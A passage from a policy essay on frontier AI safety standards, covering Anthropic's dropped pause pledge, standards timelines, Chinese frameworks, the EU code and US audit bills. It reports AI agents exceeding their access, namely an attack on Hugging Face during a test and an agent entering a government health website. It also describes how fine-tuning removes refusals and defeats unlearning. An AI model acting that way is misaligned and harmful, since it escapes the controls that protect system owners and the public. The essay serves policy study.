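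The other rows suggest that a committee should separate duties from measurements. The duties to hold back an unsafe model and to explain its risks have aged fairly well, while most of the measurements needed replacing within about a year.

The comparison also makes standards bodies look better than they should, because ISO says a standard usually takes about three years from first proposal to publication. A committee that began in January 2024 would have finished around January 2027, so in February 2026 Anthropic could still have asked it to remove the pause from the draft.

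### Whether Anthropic's reasons count against fixing the pledge

Anthropic's main argument was that one cautious company could make the world less safe by stopping while others continued. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive told *TIME* unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is a reason for a shared rule, since caution puts a company at less of a disadvantage if its competitors have the same duty. A voluntary standard would reduce that disadvantage only if competitors adopted it and kept following it. Anthropic could still have stopped claiming conformity with such a standard in February 2026, though its customers would have noticed and the standard would have stayed in place for everyone else.

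Karnofsky is more pessimistic about coordination than Anthropic is in its official policy. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity, so he does not see the race to powerful AI as mainly a coordination problem. If he is right, a voluntary rule would fail however well a committee wrote it, and only a law could hold those companies back.

Anthropic also found that its thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. That is an argument against locking their wording into a standard. It is a weaker argument against requiring developers to act, because when Anthropic could not tell whether a model had crossed the biological threshold, it applied the safeguards anyway, as a "cannot rule out" trigger would require. The ambiguity did more to undermine Anthropic's hope that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act too.

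The most serious objection to the old text is that nobody could meet some of its apparent requirements. The research organisation RAND has described a security level meant to stop the most capable state attackers, and says reaching it is "currently not possible". If a standard had required that level, developers would have had to stop, abandon the standard or claim security they did not have. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to find that models were below the thresholds, because finding otherwise could have forced a damaging pause. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. An independent assessor would face less of this pressure, but the developer would still have a strong reason to withhold unfavourable evidence.

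Together, these are good reasons for not having fixed the detailed controls and thresholds, but much weaker reasons against a basic duty to hold back a model until its developer can show that certain achievable safeguards work.

Anthropic's conduct since then supports both sides. On November 30, 2026, it announced that it had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). No incident had prompted it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused general releases of new advanced models. Anthropic therefore slowed down nine months after dropping the pledge, though no rule required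 it to.

But the same announcement came with a call for rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. Yet according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he wants a law that would block developers from training or deploying models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. That is close to the pledge Anthropic gave up, but it would apply to every developer.

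### The speed gap

Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, in slightly less time than ISO usually takes to publish one standard. Only two of the later versions were broad revisions, the first about 13 months after the original policy and the second about 16 months after that. A committee could have skipped the smaller edits but would still have needed a major revision roughly every year. At ISO's five-year review, members can confirm a standard unchanged.

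The models change faster than the policies. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute both estimate that the length of task a model can complete has recently doubled about every four months. At that rate, it would double nine times in three years, a 512-fold increase. If models could complete one-hour tasks when the committee began, they could complete 512-hour tasks, about three months of full-time work for one person, by the time the standard was published.

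The result depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Period | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months (ISO's fastest standard target) | 23 times | 6 times |
| 3 years (usual development time) | 512 times | 35 times |
| 5 years (review cycle) | 32,768 times | 380 times |

METR's estimate for 2019 to 2025 was roughly seven months. The larger figures are extrapolations that nobody can currently check, because METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

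The calculation is strong evidence against putting a fixed list of tasks in a standard. Even at the slower rate, models would probably solve the hardest tasks on the list before the standard was published. The test could then no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a very dangerous one.

A 512-fold increase in time horizon need not mean a 512-fold increase in risk. Time horizons are measured mostly on software tasks, so a longer one is weak evidence of whether a model can guide someone through a laboratory procedure. Harm also depends on who has access, what safeguards they face and whether anyone attempts an attack. Risk could rise sharply when a model gains one missing skill and then barely change over several more doublings. Some clauses hardly depend on capability. A rule that someone outside the development team can stop a release makes as much sense for a model with a one-hour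 time horizon as for one with a 512-hour horizon.

### Europe's late standards

The European Union shows what can happen when a law relies on unfinished standards. In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI by the end of April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In October 2025 they adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work, such as allowing a draft to skip its final vote if it passed the enquiry stage.

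The following month, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, and cited the missing standards as a main reason. The amending law, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, moved the duties for uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. Some countries' lateness in appointing authorities and many companies' lobbying for more time also contributed, but the missing standards gave those companies a much better argument. Anyone who wants to weaken a law that depends on a standard therefore has a reason to slow down the committee writing it.

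The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect on time in August 2025. Independent experts had drafted the Code of Practice for those models in less than a year, working outside the standards bodies. They consulted widely but did not need national bodies to vote for the text. A temporary code could likewise cover frontier AI until a standard is ready, as long as the law's start date does not depend on the standard.

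### Ways to keep a standard from going stale

Drafters have several ways to make a text easier to raise or replace.

A standard could set minimum requirements and a duty to exceed them. Anthropic has committed to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is significantly better and Anthropic could match it at a similar cost, though it may not delay a release. A committee could adapt this into a checkable rule that requires each developer to review published safeguards every six months, then adopt the better ones or explain why not. O'Keefe and colleagues would also forbid a company from concluding that its system is safe merely because it has completed a checklist.

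Instead of naming a safeguard, a clause in a standard can require whatever is "state of the art" at the time. ISO/IEC Guide 2 defines this as the developed stage of technical capability at a given time, based on consolidated findings of science, technology and experience. In the medical device standard ISO 14971, the term means generally accepted good practice, which is not necessarily the most advanced solution. The required level can therefore rise or fall with industry practice. If several leading developers dropped a safeguard, a company could argue that the safeguard was no longer state of the art.

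A Technical Specification comes up for review after three years rather than the usual five, but that is still enough time for nine doublings at the faster rate.

If a standard puts its tests in a replaceable annex, someone has to keep the annex current. For lists that change often, ISO can have a maintenance agency make updates without reopening the whole standard, as it does for country codes. Pistillo wants his list of precursory capabilities to work in much the same way, with regular updates and company policies that refer to it. The form of the reference matters because, under ISO's rules, a dated reference refers only to the edition named, while an undated one refers to the latest edition.

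Under ANSI's continuous maintenance procedure, anyone can propose a change to a standard at any time, and the committee has to act on it by a published schedule. ASHRAE, an American engineering society, maintains its main standard on energy use in buildings this way. It issues changes between editions and publishes a new edition about every three years.

ISO's Publicly Available Specification, a document for urgent needs, lasts three years. The committee can extend it once, for up to three more years, and then has to convert it into another kind of document or withdraw it. Frontier AI tests would need to expire much sooner.

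The costs and warning signs below are inferences from how each device works.

| Device | Main cost | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to exceed a minimum | Disputes over which safeguard is better and what it costs | Developers stay at the minimum and repeat the same explanations |
| "State of the art" | Less predictable audits | Two assessors disagree about the same safeguard, or companies cite one another's weaker practice |
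| Technical specification | Less weight with customers and regulators | The committee confirms the text although its tests no longer separate models |
| Replaceable annex | Whoever maintains the annex can quietly change how strict the standard is | New models reach the market before the annex has tests that challenge them |
| Continuous maintenance | Constant work, which favours companies with full-time standards staff | Proposals pile up, or most successful ones loosen requirements |
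| Expiry date | A possible gap in the rules | Repeated extensions, or a test that lapses with no replacement |

An expiry date needs a rule for what happens if the committee misses it. If the duty simply lapses, a developer that dislikes the test can benefit by blocking its replacement. For the cyber threshold, the drafters could write:

> The developer shall use the current edition of Annex A. Each edition expires 12 months after publication. If no edition is in force, the developer shall treat the model as having reached the threshold unless an independent assessor accepts other tests.

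Developers would then have a reason to help renew the annex, because without it they would have to apply the safeguards or persuade an assessor. One drawback is that the committee's critics could try to block a new edition to make release harder, though the assessor's power to accept other tests limits this risk. The length of tasks that models can complete could still double three times in twelve months, an eightfold increase, so the annex would need some tasks that no current model can complete.

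## Bringing in Chinese developers

The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai publish the weights of many of their advanced models. People anywhere can download and run these models, including in countries whose own developers follow a strict standard. A frontier standard that only American companies adopted would therefore leave a large gap. Chinese developers have made safety promises, but few have published anything as detailed as an American framework.

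### What the companies have promised

Zhipu (now Z.ai) signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and two other Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later. Signing committed them to publish a safety framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that none had done so by the end of 2025. In all, eight of the twenty signatories had missed the commitment, so the failure was not limited to Chinese companies.

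More companies have signed promises within China. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed the safety commitments of the AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed association. They agreed to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards and fix vulnerabilities promptly. In July 2025, five more companies signed an updated version, which adds a promise to strengthen assessment of misuse "in frontier fields". Zhang and colleagues think this may refer to catastrophic misuse. Nothing in their account of either version suggests that the companies agreed on capability thresholds or conditions for holding a model back.

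Outsiders also have little to check the promises against. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey of thirteen Chinese developers in which only three had published results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills but has not released the results. Government-affiliated researchers have published a little more. In November 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology reported on fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team and rated two high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without professional skills could produce complete attack code, which is close to a measure of uplift.

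### The Shanghai framework and an American one

The most developed Chinese text is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, wrote with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. They released it in July 2025 and have since issued version 2.0. Its structure is similar to that of Google DeepMind's framework.

| | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Google DeepMind |
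|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | "Yellow lines" as early warnings, "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes | Alert thresholds, then Critical Capability Levels |
| Tests | Before development, before release and after release | A full assessment before the first outside release, repeated if a later version has meaningful new capabilities |
| Safeguards | Past a yellow line: identity checks on users, filters and oversight of deployment. Past a red line: limits on development or release | Security and deployment measures, which the company may choose when a model reaches the level |
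| Whom it covers | Offered as an example for other developers | Google DeepMind |

A red line describes an outcome, while Google DeepMind's thresholds mostly describe what a model can do. Under the Shanghai framework, whether a model has crossed a line depends on its abilities together with where people will use it and who might cause harm with it. This is closer to ISO's idea of risk, but it gives an auditor more to interpret. One red line for biology, "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", is as ambiguous as Anthropic's "significantly help".

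The framework does name public tests for biology, including WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge, and LAB-Bench, which tests skills used in biological research. An auditor could easily repeat these tests. But, as Anthropic found with its own quick biology tests, high scores may no longer show which models are dangerous.

The Shanghai laboratory published its test results the same month in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), for which Concordia AI ran the biological and chemical tests. The report cites Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. Using the same software would make it easier for Chinese and Western testers to compare results, even if their governments never agreed on a threshold.

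### Z.ai's framework for open weights

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, found no public framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. METR's December 2025 list of published frameworks included no developer from mainland China, so Moonshot was missing too. Z.ai published a framework in November 2026, two and a half years after signing the Seoul commitments. It is unclear whether DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Moonshot has since published one.

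In the document, which Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, adapt the Shanghai framework to models that anyone can download. The adaptation is necessary because a developer cannot check users' identities, filter their requests or withdraw the model once they have their own copies. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones:

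- **Green:** the developer can publish the weights, because the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards.
- **Yellow:** the developer restricts or stages the release, for example by first giving access only to approved researchers.
- **Red:** the developer suspends the release and re-evaluates the model.

An attacker can often remove a model's safeguards easily by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further. A small number of harmful examples can be enough to undo its safety training. Researchers have also used fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples to defeat leading methods for making models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Filtering dangerous material out of the original training data works better, but a user can still supply the missing information through a search tool.

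Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to test what an attacker could get out of the weights, and to set thresholds lower than for a closed model. A standard could include a clause such as:

> Before publishing a model's weights, the developer shall fine-tune a copy to remove its refusals and repeat the tests in Annex A on that copy. The developer shall use the copy's results to decide whether the model has reached a threshold.

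The clause would also need to set a minimum effort for the fine-tuning, or a developer could fine-tune its copy badly and report a low score. That minimum would have to exceed a casual attacker's effort, because a skilled team can strip the safeguards once and share the result with everyone.

Other parts of the framework would be hard to audit. Tse and colleagues let the threshold vary with society's resilience, for example how well DNA suppliers screen orders. The same model could then be acceptable in one country but not in another, although people in both can download it. They also leave out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases this risk. The Shanghai framework covers it, so a developer would need both documents.

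Much of the text advises what developers "should" do, so it commits Z.ai to less than the company's name on the cover might suggest. But Z.ai has some relevant experience. Tse and colleagues report that it released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners, then more widely and through an online service, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. An auditor could use dated records to check that sequence.

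American drafters have a practical reason to study this document. No open-weight developer could conform to a standard that required every developer to monitor users after release, so Chinese delegates would have an obvious technical objection.

### How practice becomes a Chinese national standard

TC260, China's national committee on cybersecurity standards, is the body most likely to set a domestic standard on frontier risk. In September 2024 it and the national computer emergency response team published the AI Safety Governance Framework, which they updated to version 2.0 a year later. This voluntary guidance covers risks from the technology itself, risks from its applications and risks to society. It proposes grading them by how people use a system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. The risks include weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, which also appear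 in American frameworks.

An earlier case shows how guidance can gain force:

1. In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China issued rules for public generative AI services, which took effect in August. Providers whose services could influence public opinion have to register their models and pass a security assessment.
2. In February 2024, TC260 released a draft of detailed requirements.
3. In April 2025, it issued the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which covers 31 risks and includes numerical pass marks.

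The "T" marks a recommended standard, but Zhang and colleagues describe the standard's documents and tests as steps a provider must complete before offering a model to the public. TC260 took about 14 months to turn the draft into a standard, less than half the time ISO usually takes.

The 31 risks concern subjects such as prohibited content, discrimination and reliability. The 2024 draft had also told companies to pay attention to AI that copies itself, writes malware or helps make biological or chemical weapons. TC260 could return to those subjects in a new standard. Chinese law also lets industry associations publish "group standards", so the AI Industry Alliance could turn its members' practices into a more precise text before TC260 took it up.

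Zhang and colleagues propose a more direct route, in which regulators would register a frontier model only if its developer has a frontier safety policy and the model passes tests for dangerous capabilities. At a minimum, the policy would have to set several thresholds beyond the model's current abilities and name the safeguards for each. Regulators could let companies choose the thresholds or set them centrally.

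Zhang and colleagues base their case on China's system for handling emergencies. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and Chinese law divides emergency work into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Thresholds and planned safeguards would be part of prevention. Regular capability tests would be part of monitoring, much as seismic instruments give early warning of an earthquake. They also argue that voluntary promises are fragile, citing Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause.

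The proposal is attractive because it adds to checks that companies already go through. Zhang and colleagues concede that such policies work only for risks that someone can anticipate and measure, that government rules can become rigid, and that companies auditing themselves may underreport. Registration also comes too late for some dangers. A check before public release would not have covered the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which happened during a test. Regulators would need to require the policy before a developer started testing its most capable models.

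### China's vote and three possible groups

China has one vote in SC 42, so it could not block a draft alone. In the earlier example of 32 votes cast, it would need eight other countries to join it in voting against the draft. Chinese companies can also gain influence by joining committees elsewhere, as Huawei's employees have done in Europe.

No Chinese proposal to SC 42 on frontier risk appears to be public. That is only weak evidence of a lack of interest, since the subcommittee does not normally publish its working papers.

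*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* rates three groups of countries that could write frontier standards with contributions from the safety institutes. One of the criteria is responsiveness, which means how quickly a group can agree on a text and revise it.

| Members | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
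| Signatories of the Seoul Declaration: ten countries and the EU | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All members of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability, the study of how models work inside |

The Seoul group, mostly American allies, could later submit its thresholds to SC 42, but China might reject them because it had no part in writing them. The second group would have to overcome American suspicion of China's role in standards bodies, and China might not want to join a forum full of American allies. The United States and China could meet alone, but other governments, companies and civil society would have little say. SC 42 already has a working procedure and broad membership, but its national bodies often lack deep knowledge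 of AI.

A group without China is poorly placed to set thresholds. If the Seoul countries agreed on a limit for cyber capabilities and a Chinese developer released an open-weight model above it, people in those countries could download the model the same day. The group would do better to draft thresholds and show them to Chinese experts before anyone treated the numbers as final.

### What the US–China dialogue has produced

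The US and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for warning each other of incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and China calls it AI. Neither quoted passage mentions standards.

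On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that, a week later, officials still had not said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would follow an alert.

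Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. The next day Trump announced that they would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details on what the guardrails would contain or how they would apply. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes this.

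By early December, the dialogue had apparently not produced a public test method, threshold or rule for when to send an alert. After the September summit, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested that its limited results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

### Where a common text could start

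Both countries have reason to fear a terrorist with a biological weapon, a cyberattack that spreads and an AI system that escapes its operator's control. Frameworks published in both countries already cover these dangers. But just before the Shenzhen summit, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* describes, the United States again tightened its export controls, this time on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, and China threatened countermeasures.

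Export controls complicate some otherwise simple requirements. To check compliance with a limit on training computation, an auditor needs cluster records, which would also show which chips a Chinese developer had and perhaps how it got them. A standard based on capability tests would require less sensitive information.

Neither the United States nor China is likely to trust the other with an unreleased model, because the testers would learn what it could do. Each country could instead test its own models in its own laboratories, using the same public method. Foreign testers could repeat the tests on open-weight models after release without anyone's permission. Chinese testers could not do the same with a closed American model, so China might reasonably ask for something in return, such as detailed test records.

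Incident reporting looks like the easiest subject to agree on, since it does not require either side to slow down or reveal how it trains models. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. He suggests starting with cases where AI agents gain unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an attack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face attack would meet Triolo's test but might not meet Chan's. Negotiators could start from TC260's emergency guidelines, which already sort incidents into four levels of severity.

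## Giving the standard force through law and audit

In China, meeting a recommended standard became a step that providers complete before they offer a model to the public. Governments elsewhere have mostly linked voluntary texts to legal duties more loosely. Some laws make compliance easier for a company that follows an outside text, while others only require a company to keep the promises in its own framework. Several also require or encourage audits, but auditors do not yet have a common text to work from.

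### Europe's code and the standard that could replace it

The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The details are in the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. A developer can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. Meta refused to sign the code, so it has to satisfy the Commission that its own methods are adequate. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

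That chapter turns the usual parts of a company framework into commitments. Signatories write a framework with risk tiers, tests, safeguards and named responsibilities, and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model they release. They have to consider four risks that had already appeared in developers' own frameworks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The chapter is stricter than most frameworks on outside testing, which signatories must arrange unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

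Measure 4.1 calls for clear, measurable thresholds for each systemic risk, with a safety margin in case the estimates are wrong or the safeguards fail. The Future of Life Institute compared the measure with companies' 2025 frameworks, and most fell short. The thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were almost all qualitative. xAI set numerical thresholds: its model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and give dishonest answers less than half the time on a test called MASK. But xAI had not tied these numbers to any particular way of causing harm or to any particular safeguard, so an auditor could easily check them and still learn little about the danger.

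Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could owe €1.2 billion. The Commission does not appear to have fined a developer under these powers yet.

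To replace the code, the Commission would ask the European standards bodies for a harmonised standard, assess the result and cite it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that followed the standard would then be legally presumed to comply, a benefit the code does not give them. The Commission's 2023 request covered only high-risk systems, and no request for general-purpose models appears to be public. The high-risk standards have been long delayed, so the code will probably stay in use for years. An INCITS or SC 42 document would give the presumption in Europe only if the European bodies adopted it and the Commission cited it.

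### State laws that enforce a company's own words

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how they approach ten subjects, including "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law does not name a standard or require a company to adopt one. A developer could probably comply by briefly describing how it takes standards into account.

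The duty to comply with the framework has more force. If a developer writes in its framework that it will follow a particular voluntary standard and then fails to, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so the standard becomes binding on that developer. The risk of a penalty also gives the developer's lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague, since a company that promises to test "as appropriate" is much harder to sue than one that promises 299 test runs.

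As amended, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's approach, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident instead of California's usual 15 days. Illinois goes further in checking compliance. Its law requires annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. A compliance audit can catch a developer that skipped a promised test, but it does not normally examine whether the test was any good.

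California has also begun to regulate auditors. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) mentions new Californian laws that "create an AI auditor validation process". The two bills on the subject, AB 1405 and SB 813, took different approaches when introduced in 2025. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report misconduct. SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to set standards for developers and certify them, with some protection from lawsuits for certified companies. Enrolment helps customers identify auditors. SB 813's approach could also give auditors a standard to apply, though a private body would write it and a competitor might use a different one.

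### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to have controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to receive the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not specify a common auditor or a single test method. The companies are to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring thinks may raise antitrust concerns. The accord suggests only that legislation may make sense "over time".

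On December 3, the companies and the White House set some dates, which CNA (2026) lists:

- by December 31, 2026, each company forms its internal team, hires its auditor and announces a process for putting the controls in place;
- by January 31, 2027, it has minimum internal standards for those controls, and aims to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

The companies are therefore due to hire auditors a month before they have to finish the standards that the auditors will presumably apply.

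*Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (Baker Botts, 2026) reports that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. The accord might still have some legal effect, because American law prohibits companies from deceiving customers. If a signatory advertised an independent audit that never took place, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could bring a case. The FTC is already investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC could do much less about a company that audited itself against easy standards and described those standards accurately.

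### Two kinds of audit in the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on July 23, 2026. As introduced, the bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the detailed rules and receive incident reports. The US Attorney General, and state attorneys general who opt in, could take developers to court for violations. Large developers would have to publish a framework that explains how they incorporate "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches". This resembles California's wording, but the Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for every framework within 180 days and review them each year. Those requirements could cite a consensus standard if one existed by then.

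The bill would require two separate checks:

| | Compliance audit | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| What it examines | Whether the company followed its own framework | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |
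| Who does it | A competent third party | An organisation with a federal licence |
| How often | Every year | A report at least every six months |

The second check is closer to what the public probably imagines an AI audit to be, but its benchmark is hard to apply. Safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. The risk estimate in the earlier example ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 a year, and the verifier would also have to estimate the benefits. Two competent verifiers could therefore easily disagree. A model that seemed likely to cure several diseases could also pass with a higher risk than one that wrote advertisements.

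The bill deals with this by having each licence applicant propose its own tests and methods. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that has promoted this model, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than Congress can amend a law. That seems right, but developers choose and hire their verifiers, so a lenient one might attract more business. As a deterrent, the Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The verifier could keep the licence by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had ignored it. This gives verifiers a reason to report problems, but perhaps so many that the important ones are hard to identify. Since catastrophes are rare, a careless verifier could also keep its licence for years.

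A consensus standard would give the competing verifiers a common minimum. The Under Secretary has to set minimum requirements for their assessments, "taking into account relevant approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods", and could use a standard's clauses on test conditions and reporting. Another bill, the Senate's VET AI Act, refers to consensus standards explicitly. The copy on congress.wiki defines outside assurance as an independent evaluation that follows either federal voluntary guidelines or consensus-driven voluntary standards.

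At least one provision of the July text may become outdated. The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it, even if more efficient training let dangerous models fall below it.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which no standards body can do. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the suspension could last 45 days under a provisional order or 90 days under a renewable final one. Breaking either order could cost a developer $10 million a day.

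None of this is law, and the bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Auditors may find this especially hard to assess, given how often Anthropic has had to rewrite its threshold for automated research.

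The revision would also change the bill's effect on state laws. The July text would stop states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident reporting duties on developers, and its sponsors aimed it at the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's November outline would let more protective state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Industry groups want one national rule. At a panel on December 1, the head of a technology trade association warned that states could adopt different definitions of AI products (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). Whatever Congress decides, states could avoid some of these differences by using the definitions in a common standard.

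States could also use purchasing contracts. The July text does not change state procurement rules, so even under the stricter version a state could refuse to buy models from a developer that did not conform to a given standard.

### Australia's plan and the Paris call

Australia announced on November 10, 2026, that it would legislate "Australian AI Standards" for frontier developers. Despite the name, these would be legal duties and not consensus standards. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six of them:

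- maintain security during development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation;
- report incidents rapidly;
- maintain and publish a safety framework;
- respond to updated standards and rules.

The last duty could bring in an outside standard, and the Australian AI Safety Institute would advise a new regulator as global standards evolve. But the government has not published a draft law, a starting date or a definition of a frontier company. It made the announcement the same day it released recommendations from a review of how an OpenAI agent got into a government health website. Officials were again responding to an incident and had no industry standard ready to adopt.

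The Paris call for AI safety and security, from November 9, commits its signatories to common technical standards that have yet to be written. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists the signatory governments as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. Ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, also signed, along with SaferAI and three other civil society organisations.

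ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the signatories will build a common framework for evaluating models, drawing on the work of the International Network of government institutes. They will also publish non-sensitive results in standard formats and collect them in a public repository. Comparable results would be very useful to a drafting committee, which now has to work from reports that use different tests and harnesses. However, the French presidency's statement sets no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

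### Which texts reach beyond the company's own

The strength of each link is an inference from the texts and accounts above.

| Law or agreement | Link to outside standards | What someone can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Strong: a harmonised standard would create a presumption of compliance | The Act's own duties, with the code as a guide for now |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Weak: the company describes how it approaches standards | Mainly the company's published framework and incident reporting |
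| Illinois's audits | None apparent in the audit duty itself | Compliance, which auditors check from 2028 |
| White House accord | Weak: the signatories plan to set standards themselves | Nothing directly |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Moderate: federal minimum requirements could cite a standard | The company's framework, federal minimums and adequate safeguards, if it passes |
| Australia's plan | Possibly strong, depending on the drafting | Nothing yet |
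| Paris call | A pledge to develop and follow standards | Nothing |

### What an auditor needs

An auditor first needs criteria. International rules for assurance work, which includes audits of sustainability reports, require criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. A developer's framework can be relevant and understandable, but it is harder to call neutral because the company wrote it. A criterion such as "acceptable risk" is also unreliable if two auditors would apply it differently.

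Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a compliance auditor could see unredacted records and interview staff, but the developer could require the auditor to work on its premises and could restrict note-taking. Those limits may be reasonable for hazardous test data, but they make it harder for anyone to review the auditor's work later. The auditor should therefore describe them in the audit report, as the bill requires licensed verifiers to do.

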